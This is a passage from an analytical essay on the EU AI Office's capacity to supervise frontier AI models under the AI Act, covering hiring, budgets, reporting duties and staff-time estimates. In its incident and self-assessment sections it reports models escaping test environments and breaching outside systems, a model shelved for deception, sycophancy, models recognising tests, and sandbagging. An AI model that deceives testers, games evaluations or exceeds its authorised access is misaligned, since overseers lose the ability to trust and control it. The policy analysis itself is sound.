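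Earlier hiring rounds were also slow. The Office advertised for technology specialists in March 2024 and was still processing their applications that December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

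The jobs are also fairly insecure. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advertisement for a legal officer in the compliance unit, offers a one-year contract with a nine-month probation period, renewable up to six years in total. Anyone who joined on these terms in 2024 must leave or find another kind of post by 2030, when the Office will need experienced people more than it does now. The Commission has a separate category of staff, temporary agents, for "highly specialised tasks", but the 40 new posts are all for contract agents.

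Only EU citizens can apply, which rules out British and American evaluators, including any who already live in Brussels. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of them move to the United States or prefer other cities, such as London and Paris.

Transformer also reports pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which I would expect to matter less. 

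The European Commission encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, more than half the member states, but it reserves no posts for them and hires on merit. Baneth knows of no formal quota but suspects an unspoken political wish for staff from a mix of countries.

The senior posts took the longest to fill. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel complained in 2024 that after more than 100 days the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. They feared that the Commission would choose the adviser from its own staff, where it was unlikely to find a leading AI scientist, and that good researchers would not join an office that lacked such a scientist. Within a similar number of days, the American institute had hired the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety.

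Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024, but both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, after model providers' duties had taken effect. By the start of August 2026, the European Commission had appointed an outside candidate, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The Office therefore had no lead scientific adviser for most of its first two years, while it helped produce the Code of Practice and hired many of its technical staff.

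The Office has still attracted some strong people. Transformer names Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Office recruited 27 technology specialists in its two hiring rounds in 2024. At least two of its staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

### Money, and the comparison with the UK

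Critics usually compare the Office with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. The table uses Transformer's August 2025 figures for the institute and the most recent figures for the Office.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140, of whom 71 in the safety and compliance units | About 250 |
| Technical staff | Most of the 36 to 40 or so in the safety unit, plus any elsewhere | About 90 |
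| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at its launch |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
| Pay | Fixed EU scales | Above typical civil service pay |
| Law to enforce | AI Act | None |

The UK institute started with about two and a half times the Office's budget at the exchange rates of the time. The comparison is rough because it uses the institute's launch funding and the Office's budget, and does not show either body's annual spending. The Office's budget also has to pay for activities that the institute does not carry out.

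The government deliberately gave the institute freedom to hire. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that it was set up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. By Voss's count, it had over 150 staff in December 2024, so it added about 100 in the following eight months. That increase is larger than the current staff of the Office's two enforcement units.

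The gap in supervisory capacity is wider than the table suggests. The UK institute's researchers do not have to build legal cases, answer complaints or write guidelines, so they can spend their time on models. But the Office can compel a company to provide documents and access to its model, which should spare it some of the research and negotiation the institute has to do.

### Duties that compete for the same people

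According to Transformer, the Office has well over 100 responsibilities. The encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office* divides the work of implementing the Act into 130 items: 39 tasks to set up its governance, 39 pieces of secondary legislation, 34 categories of enforcement activity and 18 evaluations of how the law is working. That total exaggerates the current load, because the governance tasks were due by August 2026. But the enforcement work is permanent, and the AI Omnibus has added to it.

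Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes two groups of AI systems that the Omnibus proposal moved from national authorities to the Office, which is now responsible for both. The first group is systems whose provider also made the underlying GPAI model. The second is systems built into very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

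The first group includes the main products of the companies the Office already supervises. For example, ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the Office now has to supervise both the chatbot and the models. This is reasonable because an official who has read a model's documentation is well placed to judge the product built on it, but every well-known AI company can now create two kinds of case for the same small staff.

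The rules for these systems arrive in stages, which Politis and the European Commission set out:

- Since 2 August 2026, the Office has enforced the bans on particularly harmful practices, such as manipulating people or scoring them unfairly. It has also enforced transparency rules, under which chatbots must identify themselves as machines and deepfakes must carry labels.
- On 2 December 2026, new bans took effect on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. A grace period for labelling the output of older systems ended on the same day.
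- On 2 December 2027, the postponed rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start to apply, followed on 2 August 2028 by those for high-risk systems inside regulated products. Some of these systems will presumably fall within the Office's remit.

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum percentage for breaches of the GPAI rules. Cases about sexual deepfakes are also easier for the public to understand than cases about flawed risk assessments. The Associated Press described the Office's enforcement team mainly as a response to explicit images, fake videos and hacking. Politicians may well want results on those problems first, even if the safety unit considers other risks more dangerous.

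The Office has also opened three channels for complaints and reports, which add to its work. Any person or company can file a complaint about an AI system that the Office supervises. People who work with AI providers can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a GPAI model can report the model's provider. These channels may turn up information that officials would not have found, but staff have to read each message, protect the sender's identity and decide what to do. The European Commission lists "triaging incoming communications" among the tasks of the Office's new operations specialists.

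Complaints determine less of the Office's agenda if it is free to ignore them. An early draft of the Omnibus from the Council, where member-state governments negotiate, would have obliged the Office to open proceedings over an AI system whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers of Artificial Intelligence Office* reports that a later draft merely allowed it to open an investigation. This discretion matters a good deal to a short-staffed office, since a strict duty to act would let any well-prepared complainant force it to assign staff to a case.

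Weak national authorities may add to the Office's workload. Member states had to name their contact points for the Act by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 states in March 2026. The Office advises national authorities and can investigate jointly with them, so it will probably get more requests for help from authorities that start late.

The Office also does policy work. In November 2026 it briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, on enforcement, innovation, the EU KIDS Act and an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It has drafted a template that certain users of high-risk systems will need for their fundamental rights assessments.

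Much of this work belongs to other units, so not all of it should be counted against the 71. But the job descriptions for the safety and compliance units are also broad. The technology specialists who evaluate GPAI models will also investigate infringements of the Act, track the market and help develop policy. The legal officers will work on cases, secondary legislation, guidelines, codes and standards. The Commission has not set aside a fixed number of people for systemic-risk models. In 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel questioned whether one organisation should combine innovation, safety and regulation, since these aims often conflict.

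### Calls for a larger office

Voss wanted the safety and compliance units to have over 200 staff by the end of 2025, most of them working on the most advanced models. He based that number on comparisons with the UK institute, which had five times as many people as the EU had working on the Act despite having no law to enforce, and with the team that enforces the DSA, for which Virkkunen had promised 200 staff. The DSA comparison shows that the Commission can find that many staff when it wants to, but it doesn't establish how many people are needed to supervise AI models. In August 2026, the two units had about a third of the staff he had asked for. By that autumn, according to Uuk, Voss was saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology.

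Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead and recommended a lower, later target of at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts repeated the figure in an open letter, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* ("The EU AI Act has 36 officials", 2026) on the Czech site AI Founders.

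A staff of 160 would be more than four times the 36 people in the safety unit, but only a little more than double the 71 in both units. If the Commission fills its 40 posts in 2027, it would need only about 50 more people over the following three years to reach 160. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models worldwide will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The Office will not supervise all of them, but 160 people in 2030 would not be excessive.

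AI Founders expects the present team to enforce selectively, mostly in response to complaints, and thinks systematic enforcement would become realistic with about 80 staff, half of the 160. That threshold is suspiciously convenient, since the two units together already have nearly that many. The prediction about complaints is more plausible, at least for AI systems.

Another open letter, from Pour Demain, The Future Society and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, went to EU leaders in November 2026. Uuk reports that these organisations asked for the capacity to check providers' claims about matters such as compute use and test results. This request is more useful than a headcount because it specifies a task the extra staff would do.

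Most of these critics belong to organisations that want stricter AI regulation, so they have an interest in a larger regulator. Their complaint about capacity is still hard to dismiss, because the Office fell short of its own hiring plan for 2025.

The Commission gave its fullest answer when Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced AI. Virkkunen replied with the staff numbers and pointed to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. According to Pisonero Hernández, she also stressed that from August 2026 companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, provide access to their models. The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel and hired testers.

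ENISA's experts can help with cyber risks, though less obviously with biological weapons or loss of control. Compulsory powers let officials get information from companies without having to persuade them. But as the Office obtains more documents and access to models, it needs more people to use them. Virkkunen told Parliament how many staff the Office has, but did not estimate how many hours it takes to supervise a model.

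## How much work one model creates

The AI Office can start work on a systemic-risk model before training has finished, and its responsibility lasts for as long as people in the EU use the model. The Act sets few deadlines for what happens in between. For signatories, the Code of Practice supplies most of the others. A model that causes no trouble produces these documents:

| What the Office receives | When | What the Office must decide |
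|---|---|---|
| Notification that the model exceeds or will exceed the 10^25 line | Within two weeks of the provider knowing | Whether the compute figure is plausible |
| Arguments that the model poses no systemic risk, if the provider has any | With the notification | Whether to accept them |
| Framework | Within five business days of the provider confirming it, which must happen within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release | Whether the provider's methods look adequate |
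| Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim report | Whether to leave the model alone, ask questions or investigate |
| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for a provider's most capable models, and after material changes | Whether the risk is still acceptable |

Suppose a company reserves chips in January for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the model in September. The company notifies the Office in January and, if it does not have a Framework yet, sends one in February or early March. The Office may then receive no more documents about the model until release day, although it can ask about the model in a technical compliance dialogue.

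### From notification to release

A notification should be quick to handle. A technology specialist checks the compute estimate, and someone adds the model to the list the Commission has to publish.

A rebuttal takes longer because the specialist has to compare the model's test results with those of the most advanced models, and a legal officer has to write a decision that would survive a challenge in court. Rebuttals will probably become more common as more models well behind the frontier cross the threshold. Accepting a rebuttal saves the AI Office work later, since the provider no longer has the systemic-risk duties for that model.

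A Framework covers all of a signatory's systemic-risk models. It defines the levels of risk the signatory considers unacceptable, the tests that show how close a model is to them, and the safeguards required at each level. The signatory must review it at least once a year. The Office doesn't formally approve it, but the officials who handle that signatory need to know it well because the Model Reports apply it to each model.

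The Model Report is probably the longest document to read. The provider uses it to describe the model and explain why the risk is acceptable, and includes test results, safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators. Leading developers publish similar documents, called system cards, which often exceed 100 pages for a frontier model. Several people need to read a Model Report, because an expert on cyberattacks can't easily judge a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons. The report may arrive on the day of release, so customers could be using the model for weeks before the Office has formed an opinion of it.

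None of the Code's dates bind a provider that has not signed, so the Office has to request the equivalent information.

### Updates and incidents

The six-monthly updates apply only to a provider's own most capable models. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to keep updating its report on a model it has since surpassed, unless something material changes. But a company whose best model is two years behind the frontier must provide as many regular updates on it as OpenAI does on its best model. The Code waives the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is at least as safe as a comparable model the provider has already assessed. These exceptions should keep the paperwork on older models fairly light.

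Serious incidents follow a faster timetable. Under the Code, a signatory must send a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems;
- ten days for a death;
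- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident that lasts three months therefore produces about five reports. Someone with technical knowledge at the Office has to read the first report at once and judge whether the danger is continuing, because the Office may need to act before the cause is clear. Providers that haven't signed the Code only have to meet the Act's looser deadline of "without undue delay".

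The first prominent incidents became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Accounts differ on how the EU found out about the Hugging Face breach. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the blog post.

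OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, more than a month after the disclosure, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). Even with direct access to all the evidence, the company needed weeks to explain what had happened.

### When the Office needs more

If documents and informal dialogue leave doubts, the Office can send a request for information. Lawyers and technical staff have to draft it together, because the questions must be precise enough that a vague reply would count as incomplete. The same people then have to compare the replies with the Framework, the Model Report and the provider's earlier statements. Euractiv reports that if a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply.

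The Scientific Panel can also start this work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the panel's members can ask the Office to request information, and a simple majority can issue an alert about a model. The panel has 60 members, so a request needs at least 20 of them and an alert needs 31 if everyone votes. The Office then has to examine the panel's reasons and decide whether to act.

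An evaluation takes much more work. Officials must consult the AI Board, choose experts and check their independence, arrange access to the model, run the tests and write up the results. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, so the consultation alone could take months unless the Office does it in writing. If the tests reveal a serious problem, staff must negotiate or order corrective measures, then check that the provider has carried them out. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines only entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

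### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, thought understated their importance. He took them as a sign that the Office expected providers to have used the previous year to determine whether their models posed systemic risk and to prepare their documents.

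Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv on 26 August and described two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The second set went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered the systemic-risk duties. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know:

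- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

News reports often merged the two sets. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen's account makes it unlikely that all of them had to answer the systemic-risk questions, and only twelve developers had a model on Epoch's mid-2025 list. The figure of 30 is better evidence of how many GPAI providers the Office deals with than of how many have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

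Some accounts date the confirmation to 29 August, a Saturday. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission confirmed the number of companies on 1 September but did not name them. The public accounts do not mention the deadline for replies.

Virkkunen did not name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients until October. In an interview with the German news agency dpa, she added that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). On 9 October she addressed a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about models escaping human control. The panel also discussed whether models are becoming harder to monitor and whether AI is starting to improve itself.

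By then the Office had moved from asking about general practices to asking about the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg dates the requests about the incidents to October. This fits Virkkunen's remark in August that the first round had left out some providers because the Commission was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those providers, although Huxiu lists both as recipients of the August requests.

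In November, the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for more details. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. These may have been follow-up questions or the October requests reported late.

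On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, 15 weeks had passed since the Office sent its first requests, and more than four months since the companies disclosed the breaches.

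This is a reasonable pace for a new regulator handling an unfamiliar kind of case. But the early stages alone can take this long even when the facts are partly public and both companies are cooperating to some extent.

The Office also has to work out whether the Act covers the incidents. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before release fall outside the Act's definition of a GPAI model. Huxiu's commentary argues that this may exclude the OpenAI model involved, which it describes as an internal research model never intended for release. Constantin reports that lawyers raised a similar objection in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, since it covers risks that arise from developing a systemic-risk model. But the Office's lawyers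 will need a convincing case that the Act applies before they can use the technical findings against either company.

### Work per provider and work per model

Most of the August questions were about how a company operates. A company usually has one copyright policy, one security team and one way of dealing with outside evaluators, so a single reply can cover all its models. The Framework and much of the regular dialogue can also cover all of a company's models. The Office has to do this work once per company, whether the company had eight models on Epoch's list, like OpenAI, or one, like Aramco.

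Notifications, rebuttals, Model Reports, updates and evaluations mostly increase with the number of models. Similar models from the same provider take somewhat less work, because officials who have read one Model Report can get through the next one faster. A model from a new provider takes the most work, because the Office has to learn how the company operates before it can make much sense of the documents.

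Incidents don't fit either category because their number depends more on how capable the models are, how many people use them and how carefully the company tests them. One frontier model could create more incident work in a year than dozens of less advanced ones.

### An illustrative calculation

The Commission has not published how long any of these steps takes. A rough calculation can still show how the Office's capacity compares with the growing number of models. It rests on three assumptions:

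- The safety unit has 40 people, and all of them handle cases.
- Each spends 120 days a year on casework, a little over half of a normal working year. The rest goes to policy, recruitment, training and other duties. This is a guess.
- Every model above the line needs supervision and takes the same amount of time.

The unit then has 40 × 120 = 4,800 casework days a year, or about 145 days per model for the 33 models on Epoch's list. That would fall to about 29 days per model with 165 models, Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, and to about 16 with 306, the top of their range.

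With a total of 145 days, the Office could read the documents carefully, hold regular discussions and follow up a few problems. With 29 days, three specialists could spend two weeks on the Model Report, leaving almost no time for updates, incidents or requests. With 16 days, the Office could do little more than read the main documents and check that nothing was missing.

Keeping staff time at 145 days per model would take 200 staff for 165 models and about 370 for 306. These totals do not depend on the guess of 120 days, because five times as many models need five times as many people, however long each person spends on casework. Counting all 71 people in the safety and compliance units would raise the 29 days per model to 52, but the compliance unit also has to deal with the rest of the Act.

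The starting number of models is less certain, because 33 is a worldwide count from mid-2025. If 20 to 40 models must comply in full today, as estimated earlier, the unit has 120 to 240 days for each.

The assumption that models never leave the market is too pessimistic. If providers withdrew every model after two years, only those released in 2027 and 2028 would remain at the end of 2028. Under the median forecast, that is 165 − 77 = 88 models, or 55 days for each. If providers withdrew models after three years, 120 would remain, with 40 days for each. The actual number would be somewhat higher because companies can't recall copies of open-weight models.

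The calculation also changes if much of the work is per provider. Suppose the Office spends two-thirds of today's 4,800 days on work it does once for each of the twelve developers on Epoch's list, and one-third on the 33 individual models. Each provider then takes about 267 days a year and each model about 48. The table shows how many staff the safety unit would need at the end of 2028 to maintain the same level of attention.

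| Assumptions for the end of 2028 | Models | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| All work is per model, and no models leave | 165 | 200 |
| All work is per model, and models leave after three years | 120 | 145 |
| All work is per model, and models leave after two years | 88 | 107 |
| Two-thirds of work is per provider, with 24 providers, and no models leave | 165 | 120 |
| Two-thirds of work is per provider, with 12 providers, and no models leave | 165 | 93 |
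| Two-thirds of work is per provider, with 24 providers, and models leave after two years | 88 | 89 |
| Two-thirds of work is per provider, with 12 providers, and models leave after two years | 88 | 62 |

The range is wide, but even the most favourable case requires one and a half times as many people as the unit has now. If half of the 40 posts planned for 2027 went to the safety unit, it would have about 60 people, just short of what that case requires. That case is also unlikely, because it assumes that no new company starts training models above 10^25 FLOP. With 24 providers, the unit would need at least 89 people. Pour Demain's target of at least 160 staff by 2030 falls inside the range, though it presumably also covers some legal staff.

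These figures are averages, and a serious case can take far more time. If ten people had worked full time on OpenAI and Anthropic from 24 August to 4 December, they would have used 750 working days, nearly a sixth of the unit's annual total, before the Commission had opened a formal investigation. If the unit had 165 models to supervise, 750 days would equal a full year's supervision time for 26 of them.

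## What the Office takes on trust from providers

Even with 145 working days for each model, the AI Office could not repeat all of a provider's safety tests. Most of its supervision consists of reading what the provider has written about those tests.

The Act deliberately makes providers responsible for testing. EU product law already lets the manufacturers of most toys and machines assess their own products and declare them compliant, and authorities inspect a small share of them later. Article 55 takes the same approach. If officials had to test every model before release, they would need far more staff and computing power, and companies would have to wait for the results. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU defends the law as strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face heavy fines or bans. But that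 threat only works if the Office can tell when a company has assessed or reduced its risks badly.

Providers write all the documents listed in the previous section, and non-signatories also write the reports the European Commission expects on how they intend to comply. Full test logs and records of internal decisions stay with the providers unless the Office asks for them.

### Inside a Model Report

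The Code's chapter on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies what a Model Report must contain, starting with a description of the model: how the company trained it, what it can do, how people use it and how its versions differ. Once the model is on the market, officials can check some of this by using it, but they can't check the training data or the versions that only employees use that way.

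Every signatory must then consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity, either in numbers or with a word such as "moderate". Officials can easily tell if one of the four is missing and can compare scenarios between companies, but they cannot see a scenario that an employee raised and a manager deleted.

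Providers must report every test result that helps to explain a model's risks, along with how they ran and scored the tests. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, and says testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where necessary. Testers must also try at least as hard as a real attacker would to get the model's best performance. This effort, called elicitation, is difficult to judge from a written report. A low score on a biology test may mean that the model is weak in biology, or that the testers gave it poor tools and too little time.

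To help officials interpret the results, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but they will usually miss rare behaviour. If a problem occurs in a share *p* of all outputs, the chance that five random samples include it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5:

| Share of outputs with the problem | Chance that five samples show it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
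|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

The Office can ask for more samples, and the company must then supply a sufficiently large number. But reading 299 samples at five minutes each takes about 25 hours, and the record of an AI agent working on a long task takes much longer than five minutes to read. The Office also has to trust that the company picked the samples at random.

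The company then compares the results with its own limit for acceptable risk. It sets that limit by dividing each of the four main risks into tiers in its Framework, based on what a model can do, and adding a safety margin it considers appropriate. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The Code doesn't specify where any tier should begin, so two companies could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions while both following the Code.

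Officials can check whether the results fall on the side of the threshold that the company claims. They can also check whether the company has moved the threshold, because every new version of a Framework needs a date and a list of changes with reasons. If a company raised its threshold for cyberattacks a month before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, the list would show the change. Whether the original threshold was sensible is a scientific question that nobody can answer for several of these risks.

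The section on safeguards covers both safety and security measures. Safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, affect what users can do with it, so officials can try to get around them with an ordinary account. Security measures protect the model from theft and stop it from escaping, and outsiders cannot see them. A company can describe its sealed test environment in good faith without knowing that it has a hole. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code before their models reached outside systems in the summer of 2026. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the Office's requests on security covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

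Finally, the company must explain why the model's risk is acceptable, how it decided to release the model, and under what conditions its argument would no longer hold. Those conditions are probably the most useful part for a short-staffed office. If a company writes that its argument depends on users being unable to remove a safeguard, and a researcher publishes a way to remove it, officials know which report to reopen. The account of the decision is much harder to verify. A Framework must name who is responsible for risk, and a legal study the Commission published in October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, includes a checklist for doing so. An official can check that the person who monitors risk does not also run product development, but cannot check whether anyone listens to that person.

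The report also has to include any available reports from outside evaluators. If none took part, the company must explain why, and one acceptable reason is that it searched early and found nobody qualified. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that its enforcement will take into account that outside evaluation is still developing and evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent.

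Some of the information in the report is valuable because only the Office receives it. The company must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and it should report changes such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. It must submit all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. An American company might therefore withhold the results of tests that involve classified information about nuclear weapons. The public sees a summary at most, so independent researchers can't check the full report for mistakes.

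A complete and well-organised document proves fairly little, because one can be written for a company that doesn't exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the Code and covers monitoring, outside assessors, Model Reports and the allocation of responsibility.

### More trust for signatories

In a press release reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, the Commission promised companies that sign the Code a "reduced burden and increased legal certainty". Under the Commission's guidelines, the Office will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and the Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments. A company that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

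Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, PPC Land reported. The European Commission suggests that non-signatories explain their compliance with a gap analysis, which compares their measures with those in the Code one by one. They can expect extra requests from the Office, which may include demands for access to their models. The Office will also typically ask them for more detail, including on changes they make to a model after release.

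The arrangement saves the Office time mainly because signatories answer the same questions in roughly the same order. An official who has read Google's Model Report knows where to look in Anthropic's. With a non-signatory, officials must first work out which documents cover which duty, then decide whether a different method is good enough.

The Commission has not published an estimate of the staff time saved when a provider signs the code of practice, but a rough one can be made from the previous section's figures. At about 267 days a year for each provider and 48 for each model, supervising Meta, which has two models on Epoch's list, would take 363 days. If a non-signatory needs 50% more time, Meta's refusal to sign adds about 180 days a year, the work of one and a half people. If half of the twelve developers refused, the Office would need about 1,200 extra days, or ten people, a quarter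 of the safety unit.

The Office can easily handle one company outside the Code, like Meta, but not six. This gives the larger signatories some leverage, because the Code is voluntary and a company that felt harshly treated could leave and demonstrate compliance in its own way. I don't know of any company that has threatened to do this, but officials must be aware of the possibility.

Trust also influenced the August requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they left out some providers already in close dialogue with the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably among them. If so, the dialogue had not given the Office what it needed, because it had to send both companies formal requests by October.

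### How well companies assess themselves

One reason to rely on providers is that, before release, only they have the model, its training data and its complete test logs. They also employ the people who know most about how the model behaves, at salaries the Commission can't match. If things go wrong, they are liable both to the Office and to customers, who might leave after a serious failure. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety work matched the Code. This suggests that the prospect of enforcement already affects how companies present their work, though not necessarily how they do it.

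Companies have also acted on unwelcome results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

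This is the best evidence so far that self-assessment can stop a release. Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, and the Office had not ordered it. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, two months after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Outsiders also hear about a problem only if the company's tests find it and the company or a journalist makes it public, so nobody can count the models that passed when they should have failed. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, after judging it by the company's own standards. The Office would find it hard to tell from documents alone whether OpenAI had made the model more honest or only better at passing the tests.

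The first argument against relying on providers' reports is that providers choose the tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. In its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the results of its standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The tests it used to approve releases included none specifically for flattery, so a Model Report on the update could have been entirely accurate and still missed the problem.

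Some companies have disclosed much less testing than OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The other four were Meta, xAI and Zhipu, which each have two models on Epoch's list, and DeepSeek. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, published the index just before the Act's duties took effect, and could judge only what companies disclosed. Even so, the difference between the two groups was large, and the Office would be ignoring it if it trusted all signatories equally.

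Competition can also affect where companies set their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include acknowledging the change publicly. OpenAI deserves some credit for writing the clause down, but the clause makes its safety standard depend partly on its least careful competitor. The Code allows a company to update its Framework, so the Office would have to argue that the new standard was inadequate.

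A more recent problem is that models can recognise tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that in one automated set of behavioural tests, the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of conversations. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, a company can run the test properly, report the result honestly and still be wrong about how the model will behave in use. In the Code, the European Commission tells signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately scoring low.

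The Office knows how serious this problem is mainly because a few companies looked for it and published what they found. A company that never looks will have a cleaner Model Report. Officials who compared only the results would misjudge which company was more careful, so they also need to read what each company searched for.

I find the case for having providers do the first assessment convincing, because nobody else could do it in time. The evidence for treating that assessment as final is much weaker, and it comes mostly from the companies that publish the most, which probably also test most thoroughly.

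### More models, fewer checks

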